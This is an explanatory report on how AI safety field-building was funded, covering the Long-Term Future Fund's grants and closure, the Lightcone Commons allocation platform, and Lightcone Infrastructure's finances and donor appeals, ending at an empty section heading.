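The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) turned RAISE down in 2019, but that spring it funded AI Safety Camp, Robert Miles's videos and several other projects for people trying to enter the field. Few grantmakers at the time gave small sums to individuals, so many of its applicants had few alternatives.

### From a gift to a grant

In early 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism received donations made to the Long-Term Future Fund, because EA Funds was then part of that charity. The fund's managers invited applications three times a year and usually got about 50 each time. They looked into the promising ones, often by asking people they trusted about the applicant, and agreed on a list through independent votes and discussion. The managers were unpaid and had other jobs.

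The list was only a recommendation. The Centre still had to check that each grant served its charitable purposes and that it could legally and practically make the payment. It then sent the money to the recipients, who had to spend it on the project they had applied for but could otherwise decide how to use it.

In April 2019 the managers recommended 23 grants and the Centre paid 21. Lauren Lee, a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), had asked for $20,000 to work on preventing burnout, but her application didn't meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. She revised it and the managers recommended it again in the next round. The Long-Term Future Fund reported that the Centre declined this time because it considered the work outside the fund's historical scope. The other unpaid grant was $28,000 to give copies of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction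 to winners of mathematics olympiads. Private donors paid for both projects, and they funded the books before the Centre had decided whether to. Wealthy donors could therefore act on the managers' advice more freely than the fund could.

### The April 2019 round

The managers had taken applications for about a month when an unexpected gift of about $715,000 arrived. They reopened applications for another two weeks and distributed $875,150. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) round was less than half as large, at $415,697 for 13 recipients.

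Nine of the 21 grants in April went to community infrastructure or training.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Main reason the managers gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR | $150,000 | General costs, including workshops on reasoning | Its workshops had trained and recruited people, and it might otherwise have to lay off staff |
| Vyacheslav Matyuhin | $50,000 | Kocherga, a community venue in Moscow | It had largely supported itself for four years and drew about 100 people a week to its events |
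| Shahar Avin | $40,000 | Role-play exercises for AI strategy research and training | Good past work and recommendations from people they trusted |
| Robert Miles | $39,000 | Videos about AI alignment | Nobody else in the field had worked as hard at making good videos |
| Eli Tyre | $30,000 | Many small community projects | He had done useful work that was too small for anyone to pay for properly |
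| Tessa Alexanian | $26,250 | A one-day meeting on biological risks | None stated, though they put her in touch with experienced people |
| AI Safety Camp | $25,000 | The Madrid camp | Past participants spoke well of it, and Europe had few similar opportunities |
| Alex Lintz | $17,900 | A two-day workshop on careers in AI governance | The field was young and hard to enter |
| Orpheus Lummis | $10,000 | Time to study machine learning and AI safety before a PhD | Self-study can matter a great deal to people starting out |

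These grants add up to $388,150, or 44 per cent of the round. Without CFAR, the share falls to 27 per cent. Counting three grants for forecasting platforms would raise it to 63 per cent. The managers also described those platforms as infrastructure, but they were mainly tools for making predictions. The four grants that most directly helped newcomers learn about AI safety, to the camp, Miles, Lintz and Lummis, came to $91,900, about a tenth of the round. Most of the infrastructure money supported a wider community of people interested in reasoning and the long-term future, much as the first grants to LessWrong had.

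Oliver Habryka, who recommended most of these grants, openly described his doubts about CFAR. Nearly all of its founding staff had left or stepped back, and he thought it was struggling to attract talented people. The remaining staff didn't seem excited about the introductory workshops he valued most. CFAR had also skipped its usual fundraiser after making mistakes in a dispute within the community. He recommended enough money for it to avoid any drastic decision until the next round, when he hoped to understand its prospects better.

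Habryka was technically a CFAR employee, because CFAR provided administrative support to LessWrong. He disclosed this and added that LessWrong did its own fundraising. The $150,000 therefore probably didn't pay for the forum.

He worried that AI Safety Camp could do harm, though he considered its cost small for the likely benefit. Reviews from earlier camps suggested that personal conflicts had upset many participants, and a bad experience could put talented people off the field. He also feared that the camp might become the main place to work on alignment in Europe, in which case a poor one would do lasting damage. An employee of EA Grants, which had also considered funding the camp, raised similar concerns. This was a lot of scrutiny for a $25,000 grant, whereas the write-up for the larger grant to Avin was two sentences long.

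The managers' explanations attracted more than 200 comments on the EA Forum, some of them harsh. Several readers pointed out that people who wanted grantmakers to be this open shouldn't make it so unpleasant for them. The fund later stopped requiring detailed reports because its managers were overwhelmed with applications. From January 2022 to April 2023, 11 per cent of the funding it recommended went to grants that it didn't report publicly at all.

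### More grants and the same part-time managers

*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) reports that the fund gave away about $450,000 a round in both 2019 and 2020, or $1.35 million a year. That average must be rough, since the April and August rounds of 2019 alone came to nearly $1.3 million. Asya Bergal joined the fund in 2020, became its chair in 2021, and replaced the three rounds a year with rolling applications. In 2020, the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million.

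Some of this money still went to infrastructure. AI Safety Camp got $85,000 in 2021, and Bergal listed the training programme MATS among the fund's best grants.

But the managers still worked only about three to ten hours a week on the fund, and several left to concentrate on their main jobs. Between January 2022 and April 2023, half of applicants waited more than 29 days for an answer, and a few waited far longer. Bergal accepted much of the blame. She thought rolling applications had brought in good projects that couldn't wait for a funding round, but had also left busy people with dozens of separate deadlines.

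Another drawback, according to a former manager, was that managers had little time to investigate strangers and relied on their own contacts. The fund therefore easily found effective altruists and rationalists but often missed promising people outside those circles. It also struggled to assess ambitious new organisations and sometimes relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them. The former manager didn't return after a period away, partly because they doubted a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. This is one person's account, but it fits the reasons managers gave for grants in 2019, which often included praise from people they already trusted.

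### How much came from small donors

The available figures don't separate small gifts from large ones, but they allow a rough estimate. The $715,000 gift equalled 82 per cent of the April 2019 round. If the managers spent all of it in that round, everyone else's donations covered about $160,000 of the grants, less than half of what went to infrastructure and training.

In mid-2023 EA Funds expected the LTFF to receive about $120,000 a month from the public, meaning everyone except Open Philanthropy. That rate would bring in $1.44 million a year, or 16 per cent of what the fund had given away in the year to March. Some of these donors gave far more than a small donor would, but donations had also been falling for a year and were probably higher when the fund made most of those grants. EA Funds thought weak technology stocks and cryptocurrencies partly caused the fall, which suggests that investors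 mattered more than people giving $50 from their salaries.

Open Philanthropy had supplied a "substantial proportion" of the LTFF's budget over the previous year and paid all of EA Funds' running costs. It also employed the fund's chair. Even so, most of the LTFF's money over the years had come from other sources. If the same was true in the year to March 2023, at least a third of the grants must have come from large private gifts or from money the fund had saved.

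Open Philanthropy offered to match donations two for one, so it would have provided two thirds of the money coming in while the offer lasted. With the match, the fund could expect about $360,000 a month, but its managers thought they could find $1 million worth of good grants. Bergal had to put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants they wanted to make.

Small donors probably paid for a modest share of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, and an even smaller share in its biggest years. Their money was pooled with that of much richer donors, so a camp or student who received a grant could not tell whose money it was.

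### The S-process

The LTFF's managers looked for agreement, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allocates Jaan Tallinn's money through the S-process, which lets evaluators who disagree back different projects.

Each evaluator estimates how much good another dollar would do for each project at each level of funding. An evaluator might think the first $40,000 for a camp would do more good than anything else, because it would pay the organisers, while another $200,000 for stipends would do less good than a grant to a research group. Software allocates the evaluator's budget a little at a time to whichever project has the highest estimate for the next dollar, until the money runs out. Funders rate the evaluators in much the same way, and these ratings determine the size of each evaluator's budget. Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund discuss their differences and can change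 their estimates until the end of the last meeting.

A project therefore needs only one enthusiastic evaluator with enough money behind them, which helped AI Safety Camp in 2025. But one evaluator's poor judgement can also get a weak project funded, so funders have to choose carefully whom to follow.

When several funders want to support the same project, they also need a way to divide the cost. Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka's team launched in 2026, divides it in proportion to the funders' budgets (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Suppose one funder is giving away $9 million in a round and another $3 million, and both want a project to receive $200,000. The first pays $150,000 and the second $50,000, so each spends about 1.7 per cent of its budget. An equal split would have taken 3.3 per cent of the smaller funder's budget and 1.1 per cent of the larger one's.

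If the smaller funder wants the project to get only $100,000, it pays $25,000 of that and the larger funder pays $75,000. The larger funder then pays the other $100,000 alone. The project still gets $200,000, but the smaller funder pays half of what it would have paid if it had wanted the project to get the full amount.

This gives funders a reason to understate their enthusiasm when they expect someone else to pay. Lightcone Commons describes the rule on its website as "good enough". Funders can simulate how the money would be split before committing any, and if one changes its budget or priorities, the others may change theirs in response. No grants become final until every funder has approved its own. Other funders would probably notice if one repeatedly left them to pay, though it would be hard to prove that its lack of interest was tactical.

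### Why the LTFF closed

The LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained in EA Funds' announcement that AI safety had few other funders in 2017, but by 2026 several ran large programmes for research, career changes, policy and training. Others, he said, were working out how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

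Legal difficulties were another reason. Some of the grants Parikh most wanted to make were to individuals or companies, or for work close to policy. These took disproportionate time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which by then housed EA Funds again. He found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to fit what the Centre could easily handle. The problem dated from the start of the fund's small grants to individuals seven years earlier, when the Centre stopped Lee's grant over similar legal requirements.

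The managers also had other commitments. Habryka had just started Lightcone Commons. He had cut back his work on the LTFF as early as 2020, when he said in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report that he had become less excited about what the fund could add. Parikh also ran the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

The growth in other funding explains why the managers felt free to leave, but small projects may still have needed such a fund. On the same day, EA Funds launched a replacement and argued that early, small and speculative projects needed many more funders. Total funding can grow a great deal without making a first $25,000 easier to get, because large funders often find grants that small too expensive to assess.

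Parikh and EA Funds also disagreed about who should choose the grants. He thought full-time grantmakers lost touch with the work they funded, so the LTFF had relied on people who spent most of their week running organisations or doing research. The new fund advertises its full-time team as a strength. For small grants, a full-time team seems the better choice. Bergal's slow replies and the former manager's complaint about personal networks both came from a shortage of time, and a newcomer who needs three months' rent may not be able to wait for a better-informed decision. Parikh accepted that dedicated staff are well suited to handling many small applications.

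The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers kept control of three quarters, about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope. They planned to send about $2 million of that through Lightcone Commons. The remaining quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the new fund.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons is meant for people and institutions giving away at least $100,000 a year. To join, funders should think there is a good chance they will distribute $50,000 or more in the coming round. They can choose projects themselves or follow evaluators, and they keep control of their money until the end of the round. Projects don't have to be charities. The platform can arrange grants to individuals and companies through a separate company, which avoids some of the difficulties that had frustrated Parikh.

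At the launch, Tallinn had offered $10 million on condition that others gave as much. Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures had offered about $5 million, and two anonymous donors at least $3 million and $2 million. The LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund each planned to contribute about $2 million, and two other individuals about $300,000 between them. These sums totalled about $24.3 million, 62 per cent of it from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Habryka expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million.

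That reliance on two fortunes is risky because donations can fall with the markets, as the LTFF's did when technology stocks and cryptocurrencies fell. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen of Manifund suspected that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth was heavily exposed to AI companies. If those companies lost most of their value, much of the money for the platform could disappear at once.

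Funders pay a 5 per cent fee on top of their grants, with 3 percentage points going to the platform and 2 to the evaluators whose advice they follow. The $200,000 project in the earlier example would cost its two funders $210,000. On $20 million of grants, the platform would receive $600,000 and the evaluators $400,000 at the full rate, though large funders get a discount. Paying evaluators should help with the shortage of time that the LTFF faced. It also gives them a reason to win over funders, since they earn more when funders give more on their advice.

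Rounds are supposed to take place every three months. For projects that can't wait, a funder can give someone a budget to make grants immediately. If that person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round goes back into the budget. The person takes the risk that nobody else will want to fund the project.

Habryka had promised decisions on the first round by about 23 October 2026. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided on the grants and published a report on them.

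### Friends, colleagues and the LTFF's last $2 million

Habryka was an LTFF manager, ran the platform that was to receive much of the fund's remaining money, and would help choose the grants there. Parikh, another evaluator, led two of the participating funds. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone agreed to charge no fees on the LTFF's contribution, which saved the fund about $100,000.

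A commenter on the announcement approved of the move but thought it missed the more important problem. In such a small field, many grantees would be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money, which could bias decisions whether or not anyone earned a fee. The commenter considered these conflicts inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised them.

Parikh's reason for using the platform partly answers the objection. Donors had trusted particular managers, and Lightcone Commons would let those managers keep choosing grants for them. LTFF donors should also have expected its managers to know many of the applicants. In April 2019, Habryka recommended $20,000 for a researcher who lived in the same group house as him, and disclosed this in his explanation of the grant. But donors who accepted such ties didn't necessarily agree that a manager could send their money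 through his own new platform.

Even with the fee waiver, Lightcone could have benefited indirectly from the LTFF's money. Tallinn's $10 million depended on contributions from others, so the LTFF's money could have helped release it, and the platform did charge fees on that sum. It probably made no difference, because other funders had offered about $12.3 million without the LTFF.

Keeping people out of decisions about their friends would do more to prevent bias than waiving fees. Lightcone Commons shows each evaluator's rankings to the other evaluators and funders by default, which at least lets them notice a suspicious choice. Small donors who paid into the LTFF can't see those rankings unless they have enough money to join.

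### What small donors can do now

The LTFF's direct replacement is the Transformative AI Fund, which accepts gifts of any size. Its grants are usually between $10,000 and $150,000, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page lists training and field-building among the work it supports. A project like AI Safety Camp would be eligible, but Alexanian's meeting on biological risks would now need a connection to AI. Lowe Lundin, who used to run an AI grants programme at another foundation, leads the fund full-time. The fund received roughly as much from the LTFF as the LTFF gave away in April 2019 alone, so it will need to raise much more to match the LTFF's later scale.

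EA Funds promised to publish its first quarterly report before the end of 2026. Until the new fund makes grants, donors can judge it only by its plans and its staff's earlier work. Giving What We Can explained in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it couldn't carry over its recommendation of the LTFF to a fund with a new team.

Giving What We Can's own fund for catastrophic risks had relied on two pooled funds, the LTFF and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, and both were closing. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, but only a fund for nuclear weapons policy was ready for an evaluation in 2026. It planned to assess the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, and to hold at least part of the money it received from October 2026 onward until it had finished its evaluations. A donation made in late 2026 to help newcomers enter AI safety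 might therefore not reach anyone until the following spring.

Small donors could also follow an evaluator's advice without joining the platform. Zvi Mowshowitz, who evaluated projects for the first round of Lightcone Commons, had published a long guide to non-profits the year before. He had no time to renew it in 2026, but *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave a shorter update on the platform and his top choices for donors.

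## Lightcone Infrastructure's return to individual donors

Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund or the EA Infrastructure Fund, both run by EA Funds. Habryka worked for the Long-Term Future Fund, and his role would have made it hard for anyone at either fund to judge the application fairly. This hardly mattered in 2022, when Lightcone had three large funders and was growing fast. By the end of 2024, two had stopped giving and the third had halved its payments, so Lightcone was asking its users for $3 million.

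### A hotel in Berkeley

The LessWrong team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure on 30 September 2021, according to the EA Forum's entry on the organisation. By then the team had begun to doubt that its users most needed a better website. In interviews, users increasingly said they lacked collaborators and detailed feedback. Lightcone ran an office in downtown Berkeley for a year or two, then bought a hotel in the city for $16.5 million. It spent about $6 million renovating the hotel and opened it as Lighthaven, a venue for conferences, training programmes and visiting researchers.

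Jaan Tallinn lent most of the money through a mortgage of about $20 million, which includes roughly $3.5 million for building work and carries 5 per cent interest, or $1 million a year. Most of the other building money came from SFF and Open Philanthropy. FTX's charitable fund supported Lightcone's other work and encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, but FTX gave nothing specifically for Lighthaven. Habryka later said that buying the hotel would have made sense even without FTX, though he doubted anyone would have taken the risk.

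Lightcone's spending reached about $8 million a year, and much of that seems to have gone on the building. In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one commenter estimated that renovation cost more than $3.3 million in 2022 and everything else about $3 million. Mould and water damage had raised the cost of the renovation. Without construction, Lightcone spent an average of about $2.3 million a year from 2020 to early 2023. Its spending later fell to $3 million a year partly because the building project ended, so LessWrong probably lost much less than the fall in total spending.

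### The FTX settlement

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw deposits that it had passed to a trading firm owned by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Lawyers for FTX's creditors then sued to recover what FTX had given Lightcone.

Lightcone Infrastructure settled for $1.7 million, about half of what it had received from FTX, and spent another 15 per cent on legal fees. By those proportions, FTX had given it about $3.4 million, the lawyers cost about $500,000, and Lightcone kept around $1.2 million, for work it had largely already done. The case also took up most of Habryka's energy for a year.

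Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation supplied the $1.7 million as an advance on future gifts. When SFF recommends a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn expects to pay only half of it, until the unpaid halves add up to $1.29 million. If SFF recommended $500,000, Lightcone would receive $250,000. SFF would have to recommend $2.58 million in total before Lightcone received full payments again.

The terms were generous, since Lightcone never has to make up the other $410,000. Tallinn thought the lower figure was fairer after some complicated negotiations. But under these terms, Lightcone's only remaining large funder would pay half as much as before. About half of SFF's evaluators also couldn't recommend money for Lightcone because they were friends with its staff, and Good Ventures had stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund it. Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone had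 access to a sixth of the funding it had in 2022.

### From two millionaires to a public appeal

Individual donors kept Lightcone going in 2023. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave $1 million, Scott Alexander gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. Habryka gave about $300,000, from cryptocurrency that had risen in value, and later gave up his salary. Buterin and McCaleb supplied 82 per cent of the roughly $2.45 million these five people gave. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who said he didn't have much money to donate, gave $3,250 that year, and it would have taken more than 600 gifts of that size to match Buterin's and McCaleb's combined.

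In 2024 Lightcone tried to raise $1 million on Manifund and received $82,005. Eighteen donors who explained their gifts there, excluding Lightcone's staff, gave about $15,200 in total. Their typical gift was around $170, but two people who gave $5,000 each accounted for two thirds of that total. One of the two was Austin Chen, whose account mixed his own money with a budget for making grants on Manifund's behalf. Orpheus Lummis, who had once received $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund to study AI safety, gave $70.

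The larger appeal followed in November. Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend $1.9 million more in the coming year than Lighthaven would earn. It also owed $1 million in interest deferred from that autumn. It set a target of $3 million. The first million would keep it open until May, and the second until November, when the next interest payment was due. The third would cover that payment and the rest of the year.

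One reader suggested that everyone who voted on LessWrong give $10, having misread the site's statistics and thought that 12 million people voted there. The site had about 4,000 active users a month, who would have raised $40,000 at $10 each. Reaching $3 million would have taken $750 from each of them.

Lightcone offered donors a T-shirt for $1,000 and, at first, a bench with a plaque for the same amount. So many people wanted benches that Lightcone raised the price to $2,000 within days. A LessWrong user called drethelin gave $150,000 at the start of the appeal, and Lightcone named part of Lighthaven's gardens after him.

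The appeal raised just over $2 million. The largest gifts that donors mentioned publicly were $150,000 from drethelin and three others of $100,000, about $50,000 and $25,000, together about 16 per cent of the total. Raising the other $1.7 million in gifts of $1,000 would have taken 1,700 donors, or two in five of the site's active users, so much of it must have come in larger sums. Some of the money may not have come from individuals, since Lightcone had planned to count donations from every source.

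SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund gave more in mid-2025, which let Lightcone pay the overdue interest without another loan. Lightcone had said only months earlier that Habryka's role at EA Funds made it too awkward to apply there. It needed money from institutions as well as individuals to get through the year.

### Gratitude and fair shares

Many donors had already used what they were paying for. Chen valued LessWrong and Lighthaven at about $200 a month, twice what he would pay for a climbing gym, and gave $5,000 to cover roughly two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, gave $10,000 with his wife. As a philosophy student, he had waited years for academics to reply to his ideas, but people on LessWrong answered quickly. Another donor had moved across the country with a suitcase during the hardest year of their life and rented a basement room at Lighthaven.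 The donor said the people there had shown them they weren't alone.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave Lightcone Infrastructure $3,000 as his estimated fair share. He thought LessWrong would be reasonably well funded if all its users followed a similar policy. Chin Ze Shen gave $20 on Manifund, partly to show others that a tiny donation was fine.

One person nearly gave $10 because that would have taken no thought, but decided on $1,000 after some deliberation. They considered what they had gained from LessWrong, what they might need in an emergency, and how they would feel if they read that the site had closed. They also noticed they were hoping someone else would give enough to make their own gift unnecessary, and decided they didn't want to be that sort of person.

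A free forum can raise some of its money from grateful readers, who may use it as students and donate ten years later, when they have money. But donors who have benefited from LessWrong don't necessarily know what another $1,000 will achieve. Greenblatt thought that money beyond the $3 million Lightcone needed to avoid serious cuts would probably do more good elsewhere. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, gave $50 in thanks but wasn't sure whether donating to Lightcone was a good way to have an impact.

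Another donor illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point, and Lightcone makes each 20 per cent better. Supporting Lightcone is then worth two points, more than supporting an average project. But if the best policy work is worth five points, a donor who can identify it should fund that instead. Giving to Lightcone makes most sense for people who think AI safety work is valuable but don't know which kind to back.

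Gratitude can also push people to give more than is wise. In the discussion of the next appeal, a researcher who thought they owed much of their career to Lighthaven and LessWrong wondered whether to give a four- or even five-figure sum. They had recently taken a large pay cut and paid a large medical bill, and donating to a place where they had been to parties felt more like consumption than charity. Habryka told them to give something symbolic and build up their savings.

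### LessWrong's costs and Lighthaven's

Joel Burget gave $500 to the 2024 appeal and held back from giving more partly because he thought most of the money would go to Lighthaven. Habryka told him the reverse was true. A colleague more cautiously calculated that just under half of the money raised would go to the venue that year, because of the overdue interest. Burget then doubled his gift.

Lightcone's accounts for 2025 support the colleague.

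| | Cost | Earned | Paid from donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthaven in 2025, including that year's interest | $3.6 million | $3.2 million | $0.4 million |
| Lighthaven's overdue interest from 2024 | $1.0 million | none | $1.0 million |
| LessWrong and other projects | not separated | not separated | $1.7 million |
| Total | | | $3.1 million |

Lighthaven accounted for $1.4 million of the $3.1 million, or 45 per cent. Without the overdue interest, its share would have been 19 per cent. The other $1.7 million paid for LessWrong and other work. In 2025 the team also designed websites for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, and for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. It charged about $100,000 for the *AI 2027* site, less than the staff time had cost. LessWrong therefore cost donors somewhat less than $1.7 million, though Habryka said it accounted for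 most of Lightcone's spending.

In 2024, Habryka predicted that Lighthaven would break even in 2025. It fell short, though it came closer than he had originally expected. It earned about $600,000 more than he had forecast but cost about $1 million more, although the actual cost figure may include staff that the forecast left out. About $300,000 of the cost was property tax, which Lightcone hopes to recover by winning an exemption. That would reduce the 2025 shortfall to around $100,000. But MATS, which had paid about $1.2 million to use Lighthaven for five months, was moving its next summer programme to its own space.

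One commenter thought Lightcone could close the gap by charging more. For organisations it knew well, Lightcone set a price halfway between its own extra cost and the most the organiser would pay. If an event cost Lightcone $100,000 and was worth $200,000 to the organiser, the price was $150,000 and the organiser gained $50,000. Lightcone says these proportions are typical. If they held for every booking in 2025, organisers gained about $1.1 million beyond what they paid, more than twice what Lighthaven took from donors to cover that year's costs.

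Lightcone couldn't have collected all of that, because an organiser charged the full value would have no reason to prefer Lighthaven to its next choice. The organisers also had to guess how much they would pay. But the commenter's point was reasonable, because donors were in effect subsidising the events and some organisers could probably have afforded to pay more.

The same commenter asked why the six core staff didn't halve their salaries, since the budget allowed $1.4 million for them, or about $230,000 each. Another reader pointed out that this figure would include payroll taxes and health insurance. Habryka replied that salaries had already averaged half their usual level for the past six to eight months. He didn't think he could keep people on that pay for long.

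### Samin's case against donating

On 2 November 2025, a few weeks before the next appeal, *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* (Samin, 2025) argued that donors should reconsider. Mikhail Samin had donated to Lightcone, including $50 on Manifund, where he called LessWrong the most-visited website on his phone. He later renamed the post *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*. LessWrong users voted the post down to a score of −60, though they aren't neutral judges of the organisation that runs the site.

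Samin's main complaint about Lighthaven was that it might help the companies building dangerous AI. It had hosted an event where OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, spoke, and Habryka had said he would be willing to rent it to AI companies for recruiting. Samin knew at least two donors who regretted their gifts when they heard this. Habryka answered that he would charge such a company perhaps three or four times the usual price or more, enough to cover much of Lightcone's running costs for months. He argued that the company would almost certainly lose more than it gained, so the deal would be good for safety.

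A commenter pointed out that a company that agreed to the price would presumably expect to benefit, whatever Habryka thought. He may still be right that Lightcone would do more good with the money than the company would do harm with its recruits. But donors who refuse to help AI companies at any price have a real reason not to fund the venue. Habryka acknowledged this, though he found their position strange.

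Samin also criticised Habryka's conduct. He had told Habryka about another group's plans, hoping the two would cooperate, and messaged him afterwards to ask that he use the information only for that purpose. Habryka refused a week later. Samin concluded that people working towards the same goal couldn't safely confide in Habryka.

Habryka said the request went far beyond confidentiality, because it would have stopped him from using what he knew in any future dispute with the group. He would also have refused it if asked in advance. He said he had treated the information as sensitive, as he almost always does when someone explains afterwards that it is, but that people shouldn't count on him to promise secrecy after they have told him something. Samin agreed that Habryka hadn't harmed the group but objected to his willingness to do so.

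One commenter became slightly warier of talking in front of Habryka as a result, which seems reasonable. People who need a promise of confidentiality should ask for it before they tell him something, as he recommends, though he told Samin he would usually say no. But a private dispute that caused no clear harm is weak evidence about whether Lightcone spends donations well.

Samin thought it shouldn't cost many hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to run and moderate LessWrong and add features, especially with help from users and programmers in cheaper countries. Habryka put the minimum at about $300,000 a year for a skeleton crew. He said that even a capable volunteer running the site alone would give up at least $200,000 in earnings.

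Habryka's own minimum is less than a fifth of the $1.7 million that LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects took from donations in 2025. Most of the difference paid for improvements and other work. He had argued in 2024 that LessWrong would probably die within three or four years if development slowed sharply, as the old site had after failing to adapt to mobile phones. New writing on the site more than tripled in 2025, and moderators had to sort through many posts written by AI. New tools, which a skeleton crew would have struggled to build, cut the time this took by about 40 per cent.

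Other work was less clearly necessary. Lightcone spent about eight months of staff time restructuring LessWrong's code, which would have cost around $155,000 at the rates in its 2024 budget. The site became faster, but the staff disagreed about whether the restructuring had been a good idea. Donors can reasonably think LessWrong is worth far more than $1.7 million a year and still doubt that it needs to cost that much.

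Some critics doubted that a busier LessWrong was good for its community. One, who preferred Lighthaven, thought the revived site had drawn discussion away from individual blogs, many of them better. A reader checked two of those blogs for the first months of 2017, before the relaunch. One had 62 comments on 13 posts, with more than half on a single post about politics. The other, by Zvi Mowshowitz, had 284 comments on 21 posts. LessWrong may well have taken readers from blogs like Mowshowitz's, but the other blog had little discussion even before the relaunch.

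### The appeal for 2026

Lightcone opened its next appeal on 13 December 2025, with less than a month's money in the bank. It needed about $2 million to continue as before and hoped for $3 million. If it raised only $1.4 million, it would have to mortgage a building it owned next to Lighthaven, which would cost $100,000 to $120,000 a year in interest and lost income. If it raised less than that, Habryka expected to close Lightcone and sell the venue.

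AI Safety Camp had also asked donors to help it reach a minimum, but its donors on Manifund kept their money if the camp fell short. Lightcone's donors had no such protection. The $1.4 million also covered everything Lightcone did, so someone who cared only about LessWrong had to help save the whole organisation. Habryka didn't expect to want to run the site on a much smaller budget, but he estimated that a skeleton crew would cost $300,000, so LessWrong might have survived under someone else if the appeal had failed.

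SFF offered to match donations to Lightcone. Lightcone had applied for a rate of 25 per cent, but Tallinn was still withholding half of his gifts because of the FTX settlement, so the rate fell to 12.5 per cent. A donation of $1,000 brought Lightcone another $125 in cash and reduced the amount still to be withheld by $125. If Lightcone raised the maximum of $2.6 million, SFF would pay $325,000 instead of $650,000. The other $325,000 would count towards the amount still to be withheld, bringing Lightcone close to receiving its SFF grants in full again.

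Small donors outside the United States often had trouble getting tax relief. One route for British donors charged a flat £2,000 on gifts below £102,000. Another charged at least $250, a quarter of its minimum gift. Some donors got round this by swapping donations. For example, a donor in Germany offered to give $3,000 to a charity that qualified for relief there if an American would give $3,000 to Lightcone.

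In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*, Scott Alexander asked his readers to contribute to Lightcone. He described it as a rare chance to support both an effective charity and a pillar of their local community, and mentioned that it hosted meetups for his blog. One couple gave $100,000, about twice as much as the year before, mainly because less of their wealth was tied up in private companies. Another donor, Emet Hirsch, disagreed with Lightcone on some things but gave because he found it unusually honest.

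The person who had given $100,000 in 2024, apparently Richard Ngo, decided not to give again. Replacing that gift would take 100 new ones of $1,000. He thought LessWrong deserved money for what it had already achieved, but he was unenthusiastic about Lightcone's newer projects, particularly its campaigns to influence the public and its website for a group trying to reform the Democratic Party. He would have preferred one or two people to maintain LessWrong while the rest of the team did research or built something new. Lightcone values being free to change direction, but each change can drive away donors who liked its earlier work.

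In June 2026, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, Lightcone Infrastructure's page on the donation website Every.org, showed $1,457,155 raised towards the $2 million goal. If all of that qualified for the match, SFF would have added about $182,000, bringing the total to roughly $1.64 million. The page doesn't include gifts made by other routes, and Lightcone doesn't seem to have published a final total or the number of donors. The appeal had raised enough to avoid a shutdown, but it may not have raised enough for Lightcone to carry on as before.

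Lightcone doesn't appear to have opened a public appeal for 2027 by early December 2026, though the previous one had begun only in mid-December. Fees from Lightcone Commons were also a possible new source of income.

Before the 2026 appeal closed, a reader asked whether newly rich Anthropic employees might soon cover most of Lightcone's costs. Habryka wanted no more than about 40 per cent of its funding to come from employees of the leading AI companies, with an exception for Google DeepMind's safety staff. He argued that such donors tend to share opinions and might all stop giving if Lightcone disagreed with them. He already regretted relying so heavily on Open Philanthropy.

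## Why large foundations seldom paid directly

Habryka had good reason to regret relying on Open Philanthropy. It was one of his team's largest funders from 2020 to 2023, but then Good Ventures stopped accepting its recommendations to fund Lightcone.

Open Philanthropy first recommended $300,000 for the LessWrong team's general costs, awarded in April 2020 (Good Ventures, *LessWrong — General Support*). Another $460,000 followed in May 2021 (Good Ventures, *LessWrong — General Support (2021)*). In September 2022 the team, by then called Lightcone, received two grants worth $4.5 million over two years, for purposes that included its offices as well as the forum (Open Philanthropy, *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*). The last award, in October 2023, was $2.96 million over two years (Good Ventures, *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)*). Open Philanthropy meant $2.59 million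 of it for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work.

These awards total $8.22 million, more than twice what Lightcone's public appeals of 2024 and 2025 are known to have raised. So the largest foundation in the field did pay for LessWrong directly, but it started two and a half years after the new site opened. EA Grants, BERI and a few individuals had already paid for the riskiest period. The first two grants, worth $760,000, could have covered 40 to 76 per cent of what the team probably needed from 2018 to 2021, which fills much of the gap in the known funding for those years.

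AI Safety Camp had received nothing from Open Philanthropy by 2024, and RAISE doesn't seem to have received anything either.

### Forty hours of checking

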